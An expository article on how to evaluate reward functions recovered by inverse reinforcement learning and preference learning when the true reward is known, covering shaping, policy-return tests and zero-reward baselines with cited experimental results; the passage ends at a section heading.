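# How to judge a recovered reward function when the true reward is known

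## Reward inference and what counts as getting it right

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning where a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Someone has to supply the reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent might do. In chess it can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody quite knows what to write down for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In reward inference, a researcher instead gives an algorithm examples of behaviour, or people's judgements about behaviour, and the algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published real-world use of this method. Researchers inferred the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million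 trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

Nobody can compare the inferred preferences of those travellers with their real ones, because no list of the real ones exists. In a benchmark, the designer wrote the reward function, so we can ask whether the algorithm found the right one, although "right" needs a careful definition.

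### States, policies and returns

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, and lands in a next state s′. A transition distribution T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state, and it depends only on the current state and action. A further distribution fixes where the agent starts. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition. Finally, a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times its face value. Adding up the discounted rewards along one run, or trajectory, gives its return:

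R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy has a higher expected return under that function, so a reward function can have several optimal policies.

Most confusion about evaluating reward inference comes from mixing up two reward functions. The true reward is the one the benchmark's designer fixed, and the recovered reward is the one the algorithm infers. "Policy return" always means the expected discounted sum of true reward that a policy collects, whatever reward it was trained on. Regret is the return of a policy optimal for the true reward minus the return of a policy optimal for the recovered reward, so it measures the loss from optimising the wrong function.

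### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, which record the states an expert visited and the actions the expert took. In the classic version, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes, tolls and hills for a driver. The algorithm guesses the weights, finds a policy that does well under them, and compares the policy's total for each feature with the expert's. If the expert meets fewer hills than the policy does, the algorithm lowers the weight on hills, and it repeats the process until the totals match. In the maximum-entropy version, which Rawat and Rust trace to work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, the expert sometimes takes worse actions, but the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value. The gap between the two sets of feature totals is then the gradient of the likelihood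 of the demonstrations, so the loop is ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation. Newer adversarial methods replace the weighted sum with neural networks and train a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's. These methods train a policy alongside the reward, and this policy is called the co-trained policy.

Preference-based reward learning needs no expert. A person watches two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, many times over. The algorithm assumes that the person tends to prefer the stretch with the higher return but sometimes slips, and slips more often when the two are close. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write the standard model this way, with G for the return of a stretch and β for how reliable the person is:

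P(second preferred to first) = exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

With β = 1, two stretches with equal returns are equally likely to be chosen, and a stretch whose return is one unit higher than the other's has about a 73 percent chance of being chosen. The algorithm adjusts its reward function to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible.

A benchmark for either method begins with a reward function the designer already knows. The designer uses it either to train an expert and record the expert's behaviour or to label pairs of trajectories, then gives the learner the data but not the function. The purpose is to test the algorithm, since there is little reason to trust it with an unknown reward if it cannot recover a known one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a direct comparison with the true reward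 is usually possible in benchmarks but rarely elsewhere.

### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Even if the algorithm has unlimited data and makes no errors, it may not find the true reward, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour.

The simplest case is scale. Multiply every reward by the same positive number and every return grows by that factor, so the ranking of policies stays put. A less obvious case is potential shaping. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition. Over T steps the added terms come to

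(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In the discounted sum, +γΦ(s₁) cancels −γΦ(s₁), +γ²Φ(s₂) cancels −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero as T grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

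A corridor with three states shows how different two such rewards can look. The agent walks from the start to a hall and from the hall to a goal, where the episode ends. The true reward is 0 for the first step and 10 for the second, and γ is 0.9, so the return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Giving the hall a potential of 5 and the other states a potential of 0 changes the first reward to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the second to 10 − 5 = 5. The return is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, but the reward is now split almost evenly between the two steps instead of coming entirely from the second.

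Adding a constant c to every reward is also potential shaping in a task that never ends, with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) in every state. In a task that ends, Φ has to be zero in the final state, because otherwise the shaping leaves a term that depends on when and where the episode stopped. A nonzero constant potential breaks that rule, so a constant bonus per step can change the best policy by rewarding the agent for prolonging the episode.

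Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding potential shaping to a reward preserves its optimal policies, while any other added term changes which policies are optimal in some environment. Gleave and colleagues therefore call two rewards equivalent if one equals a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies for any transition probabilities and starting states.

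Ignoring scale and shaping does not remove the whole difficulty, because some rewards make every policy optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which gave the field its first algorithms, characterises all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. When reward depends only on the state, the condition is that no other action would lead, on average, to states worth more than those the expert's action leads to, where a state's worth is its value to someone who follows the expert's policy. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition for any policy, since it makes all states worth nothing. It is therefore consistent with any demonstration, as is any other constant reward in a task without an end.

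A reward function that is zero everywhere is equivalent to the true reward only when the true reward makes no policy better than another. It always belongs to the feasible set, the much larger set of all rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Its regret is not well defined, because all policies tie under it and the regret depends on which one the training procedure returns.

Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. They proposed using linear programming to choose, among the feasible rewards of bounded size, one that makes the expert's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Ziebart and colleagues objected that real experts are noisy and do not beat every alternative by a margin. Their own model rules out a zero reward more directly, because it assumes that experts favour better actions. If every state offers the same number of actions, an expert with a zero reward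 would choose at random, so a demonstrator who visibly prefers some actions cannot have that reward.

But the maximum-entropy model allows another empty answer, in which the reward for each action is log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it in that state. The exponentials of these rewards sum to one in each state, so the model gives every state a long-run value of zero and predicts exactly the demonstrator's behaviour. This reward only records the behaviour, but Rawat and Rust show that it also equals the true reward plus a shaping term whose potential is the demonstrator's long-run values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this reward is enough to compare any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay fixed.

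A reward that only transcribes behavior is no longer enough when the transition probabilities change. Suppose a driver avoids a bridge because it leads into a traffic jam. The transcribed reward for the bridge is low, and it stays low after the jam clears. This is consistent with the result that equivalent rewards agree in every environment, because that result concerns rewards defined on each transition, including the next state. A reward defined only on states and actions has to average the shaping term over next states using the old probabilities, so the terms no longer cancel under new ones.

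How much ambiguity remains depends on the kind of data, and Skalse and colleagues worked this out for infinite data. An expert who always acts optimally reveals the least, because any reward that makes the same actions optimal will fit. An expert who errs in the maximum-entropy way, with a known level of noise, also reveals the scale of the reward, because mistakes become rarer as more reward is at stake. Even then, the data do not determine potential shaping or how an action's average reward divides among its possible next states. Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour reveal the most. They determine the reward for every transition that can occur, provided that people err exactly as the assumed formula prescribes and the comparisons include very short stretches, down to single transitions. Perfect comparisons are less informative because they reveal only an order. *A Lecture Note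 on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) has a corresponding theorem for demonstrations, which shows that without further assumptions they identify rewards on states and actions only up to shaping, however rich the dataset.

### Three aims, three tests

Whether any of this matters depends on what the evaluator wants the reward for.

An engineer may only want a policy that does the task, in which case even a wrong reward can be good enough. Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level even though it may never recover the expert's reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, so is the return, and a policy that matches the expert's feature totals earns the expert's return under *any* weights. The natural test is policy return, or regret, in the environment where the policy will be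 used. This test is fair for the engineer's purpose, but it can leave out a lot about the reward itself.

An economist is more likely to want to predict what the demonstrator will do in a different setting. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied little, so economists cannot observe the effect of a lower rate directly in past data. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated consumers' preferences under the high tax and computed how they would buy and trade cars under other rates. Roboticists have a similar need when they transfer an expert's behaviour to new surroundings or constraints. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from the problem that the rewards in the feasible set all fit the old behaviour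 but may imply different behaviour in the new setting.

Testing such a prediction means changing the environment and comparing the predicted choices with the actual ones. The prediction should match what the demonstrator does, including any mistakes. A policy that plays better than a mediocre chess player earns an excellent return but predicts that player's next move poorly. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the data don't determine how reward is divided among next states, the recovered reward can take any average value for each action whose consequences have changed. But Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that, at least for rewards on states and actions, observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments identifies the reward up to a constant.

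The evaluator may instead want to know what the demonstrator values. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir, 2007) lists cases where knowing the reward is a goal in itself, such as finding out someone's preferences. Economists need to know people's preferences to say whether a reform leaves them better off. Here behaviour is only evidence, and the test has to compare the recovered reward's numbers with the true ones, including how far apart they are. Even equivalence is a slightly awkward standard for this purpose. In the corridor, the shaped reward makes the agent seem to like the hall, though it wants only the goal. The evaluator therefore needs a convention for removing such differences before comparing rewards, which canonicalisation provides.

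### Three options and four candidate rewards

A small example shows that these tests can give different results. It adapts one from Gleave and colleagues, in which a user prefers A to B to C and the learner correctly ranks A first but puts C above B. Here an agent picks A, B or C once and the episode ends, so the return is just the reward for that option and discounting has no effect. The true rewards are 10, 6 and 0. Four algorithms each recover a different function. The first recovers the true reward divided by ten, the second swaps the values of B and C, the third gets B and C right but puts A slightly below B, and the fourth returns zero for everything.

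| Reward function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Scaled copy | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Swapped | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Near miss | 5.9 | 6 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

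## What policy return shows about a reward, and what it hides

The usual way to judge a recovered reward is to train a policy on it and measure how much true reward the policy collects. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method because the evaluator examines recorded runs, or rollouts, and they trace it to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers measure three different returns, and the same reward can look excellent on one and useless on another.

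### Three return tests

The co-trained return is the easiest to measure, because the co-trained policy already exists when reward inference ends. The evaluator only has to run it and add up the true reward. A high return shows that the procedure as a whole produced a good policy. It is much weaker evidence about the recovered reward, because the policy learned from a long series of changing rewards, of which the recovered reward is only the last.

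To get the retrained return, the evaluator freezes the final reward and trains a new policy on it alone, starting from random weights. The reward then has to give useful guidance throughout training, from the policy's first random actions to expert performance. This requires at least one more run of reinforcement learning, and usually several, because results vary with the random seed.

The transfer return comes from a policy retrained in a changed environment, such as a maze with a moved wall or a robot with a damaged leg. It tests whether the recovered reward describes the task or only the behaviour that accomplished it in the original environment.

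The example with options A, B and C has no co-trained policy, but it can show how the other two tests differ. Suppose training is perfect, so the policy picks whichever option has the highest recovered reward. For the transfer test, we remove A.

| Recovered reward | Choice and true return, all options | Choice and true return, A removed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled copy | A, 10 | B, 6 |
| Swapped | A, 10 | C, 0 |
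| Near miss | B, 6 | B, 6 |
| Zero | tie, 5.33 on average | tie, 3 on average |

With all three options available, a policy that maximizes the swapped reward earns 10, the maximum, as it does with the scaled copy. Once A is removed, it picks C and earns 0 when it could have earned 6. The near miss loses 4 points while A is available and none after A is removed, so the two tests rank these rewards in opposite orders. The averages for the zero reward assume that the policy breaks ties at random. A training procedure that breaks ties in favour of the first option on the list would earn the full 10 from a reward with no information in it. Trivial rewards also earn high returns in some real benchmarks.

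### How the test goes wrong in each direction

Gleave and colleagues object that return produces false negatives and false positives. A false negative occurs when the recovered reward is right but the reinforcement learning algorithm fails to optimise it. A false positive occurs when the reward is wrong but happens to lead to good behaviour in the test environment.

A little algebra separates the two. Write J(π) for the true return of a policy π. Let π₁ be optimal for the true reward, π₂ optimal for the recovered reward, and π₃ the policy that training on the recovered reward actually produced. Then

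J(π₁) − J(π₃) = [J(π₁) − J(π₂)] + [J(π₂) − J(π₃)]

The first bracket is the regret, which is caused by the reward, and the second is the optimiser's contribution. The evaluator measures only J(π₃), so a poor score could come from either bracket.

The second bracket can be negative only if the recovered reward is wrong, because under a correct reward π₂ is as good as any policy can be. When the reward is wrong, poor optimisation can hide the error by producing a policy with a higher true return than π₂. For example, the near miss rates A at 5.9 and B at 6. A perfect optimiser picks B and earns 6, while one that cannot tell 5.9 from 6 picks each half the time and earns 8 on average.

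Training another policy on the true reward, with the same algorithm and number of steps, partly guards against false negatives. If that policy also fails, the evaluator should suspect the optimiser. If it succeeds, the recovered reward is worse to train on than the true one, but its optimal policy might still be fine, because two equivalent rewards can differ a lot in how quickly an agent learns from them.

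Better optimisation does not prevent false positives. Gleave and colleagues illustrate them with two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. When every move succeeds, both rewards have the same optimal policy, which goes along the middle row. If the agent may slip, the optimal policy for Cliff goes along the top row, where the penalty is 1, to avoid the risk of falling into a cliff with a penalty of 4. An evaluator who tested only on the grid without slipping could conclude that the two rewards were equivalent. In the extreme case, the environment moves the agent to a random state regardless of its action. If reward depends only on the state, all policies have the same expected return, so every recovered reward has zero regret.

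### Good policies from rewards that cannot train one

The gap between co-trained and retrained return can be very large. Gleave and colleagues measured both in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They recovered rewards by four methods. One fitted a network to labels of the true reward, and another learned from comparisons between trajectories. The other two were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), an algorithm by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, one with a reward that depended only on states and one with a reward that depended on states and actions.

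They then retrained policies on each frozen reward with nine random seeds, both in the original maze and in a test maze with the wall moved. A policy carried over unchanged from the original maze runs into the moved wall. Returns are negative, so closer to zero is better.

| Reward | Co-trained return | Retrained return | Transfer return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to true labels | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
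| Trajectory comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policy trained alongside the state-action version of AIRL earned a return of −5.05, slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. But a new policy trained on the reward AIRL recovered does worse than one trained on any other reward in the table. AIRL's results vary a lot between runs, but an unlucky run doesn't explain this, because Gleave and colleagues trained it five times and kept the run with the highest true return. When they compared the recovered rewards directly with the true reward, both AIRL rewards were also much further from it than the other two.

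The last column shows why small differences should be interpreted cautiously. In the test maze, policies trained on the true reward did worse, by about 1.5, than policies trained on the reward learned from trajectory comparisons. A learned reward cannot describe the task better than the true reward does, so this gap must come from training. A gap of more than 20 is unlikely to come from training alone.

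How can a policy do well alongside a reward that cannot train one? Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable on the steps the co-trained policy takes and unreliable on the different steps a new policy takes. The form of AIRL's classifier makes this plausible. If f(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the classifier's probability that the step came from the expert is

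D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

When the policy imitates the expert perfectly, the classifier can do no better than D = 1/2, so exp(f) equals π and f equals log π(a | s). This reward merely describes behaviour, and the data determine it only for steps that the expert or the policy took. By the end of training, both go directly to the goal, but a new policy starts by wandering through the rest of the maze, where the data don't determine the reward.

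In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) go further and say that researchers cannot use the final reward from adversarial imitation to train a new policy, so they discard it. The classifier changes after almost every policy update, so it only has to indicate which way the policy should move next.

### More training, worse reward

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found the same problem in preference-based learning and showed that extra training can make it worse. Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running forward and is penalized slightly for forceful movements. In each round of learning, the current policy runs for a while, a simulated judge compares pairs of 50-step segments from its runs, the algorithm refits the reward to all comparisons so far, and the policy trains on the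 new reward. The judge compares segments by their true reward, with the occasional mistakes that the standard formula predicts.

They varied the total number of steps the co-trained policy spent in the environment from one million to eight million, and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each step count, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each of the ten frozen rewards, for a total of 50 retrained policies. They used the same algorithm and settings for the new policies as for the co-trained ones.

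A larger budget raised the co-trained return and lowered the retrained return. An engineer who tuned the budget on co-trained return would therefore have chosen the least useful reward.

McKinney and colleagues think the comparisons explain this. With eight million steps the policy becomes good early, so most of the segments the judge sees come from fast running, whereas with one million steps the segments cover the range from bad to good more evenly. A reward fitted mostly to good running may distinguish fast running from slightly faster running well, but give little guidance to a new policy that is still falling over. The experiment does not isolate the cause, but their hypothesis fits the PointMaze results.

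Their second experiment rules out the optimiser as the cause of a low return. In the "stay inside" environment, a wall with a gap two cells wide divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside and an outside half, and the agent earns reward for being inside. Because the grid is small, McKinney and colleagues could compute a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward directly instead of training one by trial and error, so if such a policy earns a low return, the problem must come from the reward.

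With a single neural network as the reward, some new policies did substantially better than the co-trained policy from the same run, and almost as many did substantially worse, with returns near zero. The co-trained policies had mostly stayed inside, so the judge had seen few segments from outside, and the network's values there were close to arbitrary. In some runs it gave an outside cell a higher reward than any inside cell. This error didn't lower the return of a co-trained policy that never went to that cell, but an optimal policy for the learned reward goes directly there.

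McKinney and colleagues then fitted five networks to different resamplings of the comparisons and used their average as the reward. Errors in cells without data differ between networks, so averaging shrinks them. With the ensembles, every new policy did at least as well as its co-trained counterpart. The co-trained returns hardly changed, so an evaluator who looked only at those would have thought the ensemble made no difference.

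The budget effect did not appear in a simpler 10 by 10 grid with one rewarding corner. More training did not hurt the new policies there, and they did slightly better than the co-trained ones throughout. A direct comparison with the true reward still showed the recovered reward getting worse after 400,000 steps, though neither the new nor the co-trained policies' returns reflected this. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small task the co-trained policy either finds the optimum in every round or explores too little for reward learning to work, which would rule out a gradual decline. They also caution that their tasks and true rewards are simple, and that fixes such as ensembles may not work on larger problems.

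They conclude, rightly it seems, that if a method's reward cannot train a new policy, the method should be described as learning a policy from preferences, with the reward as an aid along the way. That policy may be all the user wants, but it is not evidence that the method learned a reward function.

### A wrong rule that earns the right return

Retraining catches rewards that fail away from the demonstrated path, but it misses errors that the environment never exposes. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) reports a particularly clear case, found by examining what a learned reward computes.

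Their environment is a small grid, which the reward network receives as a greyscale image of 11 by 11 pixels. A goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for covering it and 0 otherwise. They trained the network on the true reward for each step of an expert's runs. This is about the easiest form of reward learning, because the training data contains no human error and the network doesn't have to infer the reward from behaviour.

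The network receives an image from before the step and one from after. To compute the true reward, it should find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second. Michaud and colleagues measured how much the output changed when they changed each pixel slightly, and found that the first image mostly had little effect. They guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible after the step and 1 if none is. With a single goal, this matches the true reward, because the goal disappears from view exactly when the agent covers it.

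They confirmed the guess with images that never occur in the task. When they deleted the goal block, the output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they showed two goals with the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. With many goals on the grid, it fell well below zero.

Michaud and colleagues then trained policies on this reward. In the original environment, these policies earned almost exactly the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. They repeated the test in an environment with goals in both corners, where the wrong rule gives clearly wrong rewards of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for everything else. The returns were again almost identical, because reaching a goal still gave a slightly higher reward than not reaching one.

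This reward passes the retrained test and even a transfer test, but it would fail under a different change to the environment. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. An agent optimizing the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn a true return of 0. An evaluator wouldn't think to build that environment without already knowing what was wrong with the reward, so transfer tests are of limited use when the reward is treated as a black box.

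The same work also reports results from two Atari games, where return is hard to interpret for a different reason. In Seaquest, the learned reward relied mainly on the score display, which changes as soon as the player scores. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, so the network had to rely on the ball instead. Michaud and colleagues trained policies on the true and learned rewards, with and without the score display.

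| Game | Return from true reward | Return from learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

Hiding the score left the outputs of the Breakout reward unchanged and made those of the Seaquest reward much noisier. Judging by returns, one would conclude the reverse, because policies trained on the Seaquest reward did better relative to those trained on the true reward once the score, its main source of information, was hidden. Much of this is probably training noise, since hiding the score also nearly halved the returns of Seaquest policies trained on the true reward, and a player doesn't need the score to play.

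### Moving the reward somewhere new

In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran all three return tests on the same rewards, so their results show where each method fails. In their task, a point has to reach the centre of a plane within five steps, and the learner sees four demonstrations, each from a different direction. For the transfer test, new policies start from places that no demonstration covered. The table gives the final distance to the goal, averaged over three seeds, so lower is better.

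| Method | Co-trained | Retrained | Retrained from new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Exact maximum entropy | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Guided cost learning, an earlier method that fits a neural network reward by maximum entropy, learns the worst reward even though the policy trained alongside it performs best. The rewards from AIRL and f-IRL still work when a policy is retrained on them, and do poorly only when the starting points change. BC-IRL, which Szot and colleagues propose, does well in all of these tests. It adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it acts more like the expert, so the reward has to be useful on the way to the goal as well as at it.

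When plotted, the AIRL reward looks like an X, high along the four demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere, so it doesn't indicate which way a policy should move if it starts between those paths. The BC-IRL reward rises towards the goal from every direction.

The highest point of the X is still very close to the goal. When Szot and colleagues trained new policies for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, the policies found that point and finished 0.08 from the goal, as close as in the original setting. So much of AIRL's failure from new starts was a false negative, caused by stopping training too early. The X has nearly the right optimum but is a poor training signal, so whether it counts as a good reward depends on whether one wants to describe the task or train policies. The figures are also noisy. AIRL's 0.53 has a standard error of 0.78, so at least one seed must have ended far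 from the goal while others came close.

In a second experiment, Szot and colleagues used a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. They trained the rewards on targets inside a cube with 20-centimetre sides, then enlarged the cube. They retrained policies on each reward in the larger space and also ran the old co-trained policies there without further training. More transfer tests should include this comparison, because retraining on a reward worth having should do better than reusing the old policy.

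AIRL's reward clearly helped with a 40-centimetre cube, where retrained policies reached 94 percent of targets and the old policy reached 57 percent. It did not help with a 55-centimetre cube, where retrained policies reached 34 percent and the old policy reached 38 percent. BC-IRL's reward still helped at the larger size, where retrained policies reached 76 percent and its old policy reached 48 percent.

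Ni and colleagues, who developed f-IRL, report both kinds of retraining for four simulated running robots. f-IRL adjusts the reward until the policy visits states about as often as the expert does. New policies trained on the rewards it recovered from a single demonstration earned 82 to 102 percent of the expert's return. The older maximum-entropy method did about equally well, at 79 to 96 percent. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward for HalfCheetah earned −3 percent, although the policy trained alongside that reward had earned only 19 percent.

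To test transfer, Ni and colleagues took rewards learned from a healthy four-legged "ant" and used them to train policies for an ant with two legs shrunk and disabled, which has to find a new way of moving. A policy carried over from the healthy ant earned −29.9, while policies trained on the f-IRL, AIRL and maximum-entropy rewards earned 141.1, 130.3 and 145.5. Ni and colleagues count this as successful transfer, and it is successful compared with the carried-over policy. But a policy trained on the true reward earned 315.5, more than twice the return from any recovered reward. All three recovered rewards lacked something that mattered for the new gait, or at least made it hard to learn, and we can't tell from the return which explanation is right.

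### Return in recent work

Return remains the standard measure. *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns a reward from a fixed dataset without training any policy. Park then trains a new policy on the frozen reward in four simulated robot tasks, with the stated aim of checking how well the reward captures the expert's intent. The paper reports the average return, the number of steps needed to reach 90 percent of the expert's performance, and the total number of steps used. This retrained test is stricter than reporting the return of a co-trained policy. However, Park does not compare the recovered rewards with the true rewards, which are known for these tasks.

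One reason is surely that the methods Park compares against, such as behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly, do not produce a reward. Return is the only measure all the methods share. A table of returns can show that one method yields better policies, but not whether the reward contributed much to the improvement.

In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work for rarely validating the inferred reward directly. They too rely on retraining, but they took more care than most in interpreting the return. They added direct imitation of expert actions to AIRL and applied it to two-player limit Texas hold'em poker. The standard training opponent in their software plays at random, and even a player who always raises makes money against it on average, so a positive return in that setting is hardly evidence of a good reward.

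They therefore played their retrained agents against an agent trained on the actual winnings, over a million simulated tournaments. The agent trained on the plain AIRL reward lost 693 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. The agent trained on the hybrid reward won 96 thousandths per hand, and professionals regard 50 as a sizeable margin. Games against a random opponent, which is weaker, might not have shown this difference between the two rewards.

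In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, Silue and colleagues varied the weight on direct imitation. They note that the weight that gives the best policy during reward learning may not be the one whose reward trains the best new policy. This is the same problem as in HalfCheetah, but with a different setting being tuned.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) started from a flawed reward that a person wrote and learned a correction from preferences. Because of McKinney and colleagues' results, they tested the repaired rewards by training new policies on them. These policies came close to optimal in three simulations: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions and giving insulin to a diabetic patient.

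They then kept training past the number of steps they had used during the repair. The pandemic policy improved and the traffic policy did at least as well as before, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. In the algebra above, the optimiser's bracket is negative in the insulin case, and the shorter training run did not reveal a fault in the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend retraining for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible practical advice, but the longer run is more useful for checking whether the reward is right, since further optimisation of a correct reward should not steadily lower the true return. Results with Szot and colleagues' AIRL reward improved with longer training, while those with the insulin reward got worse, so judging either reward at a single stopping point would have been misleading.

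### Why return is still worth measuring

An engineer who only wants a working policy can still judge it by its return, but not by comparing reward functions directly. McKinney and colleagues concede that such an engineer can keep the policy trained alongside the reward and discard the reward.

Return also reflects the consequences of errors, which are hard to judge from the numbers in a reward function. Michaud and colleagues point out that rescaling every reward is harmless, whereas swapping the values of the best and second-best states may barely change the numbers but substantially alter the policy. The near miss, for example, puts A only a tenth of a point below B, but the resulting policy loses 4 points of return.

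Training a policy on a recovered reward can reveal errors that an evaluator would not know to look for. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to defeat their own methods of comparing rewards directly. It equals the true PointMaze reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. An agent moving at random rarely reaches that spot, and an expert going to the goal is even less likely to pass it, so comparing the two rewards on either one's steps shows almost no difference. Policies trained on Mirage earned −30.4 in the original maze and −29.1 in the test maze, about as bad as those trained on the worst AIRL reward. Reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards the highest recovered reward, so it tends to uncover places where that reward is much too high, provided the policy explores far enough to reach them.

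## The zero-reward baseline in tasks that can end early

Training a new policy on a recovered reward can expose a bad reward, but a good return does not prove that the reward caused it. The policy might have done nearly as well without it. An evaluator can check by repeating the training with a reward of zero everywhere and measuring how much return is lost under the true reward.

### Scoring a reward against no reward

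Only the reward should change, so the zero-reward run needs the same optimiser, random seeds and number of steps as the run on the recovered reward. Its return is the zero-reward baseline, J_zero. With a third run on the true reward, the evaluator can compute a normalised score:

(J_recovered − J_zero) / (J_true − J_zero)

The score is 1 if the recovered reward trains as good a policy as the true reward does, and 0 if the policy is only as good as one trained with no reward. A negative score means that training with no reward produced a better policy.

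In the example with options A, B and C, the near miss earns 6, or 60 percent of the maximum. But a zero reward with random tie-breaking earns 5.33, so the near miss gains only 0.67 out of a possible 4.67, or 14 percent. The swapped reward still scores 1 on this scale, so the baseline doesn't detect every wrong reward. Once A is removed, the near miss scores 1 and the swapped reward scores −1.

J_zero depends on how the optimiser breaks ties, so the near miss can get very different scores.

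| What the zero-reward run returns | J_zero | Score of the near miss |
|---|---|---|
| A random choice | 5.33 | 14% |
| Always the last option, C | 0 | 60% |
| A starting policy that picks A 80% of the time, B 10%, C 10% | 8.6 | −186% |
| Always the first option, A | 10 | undefined |

In the last row, the true reward has no advantage over the zero reward, so this optimiser cannot be used to distinguish good rewards from bad ones on this task. When the advantage is small, the score is mostly noise, and the three returns are more informative than their ratio.

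Real optimisers break ties in less obvious ways. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. With a zero reward, no action should turn out better than expected, so the policy should stay near its starting point. If it started as a copy of the demonstrator, it may already be close to expert level. Errors in the network that predicts returns can still change the policy, especially in implementations that rescale these errors to a standard size.

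Many optimisers also add a bonus for entropy, which measures how random the policy's choices are. In soft actor-critic, the bonus works like extra reward on every future step. An even choice between two actions has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, so an agent that chooses this way with a zero reward still receives 0.69 times the bonus's weight for each step before the episode ends. With continuous actions, the entropy can be negative, and then the agent does better by ending the episode sooner.

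J_zero can therefore differ a lot from the return of a random policy, which many papers use as the bottom of their scale. Unlike a random policy, the zero-reward policy has been trained, so J_zero includes every effect that training has without information about the task.

### Why a constant is not always zero

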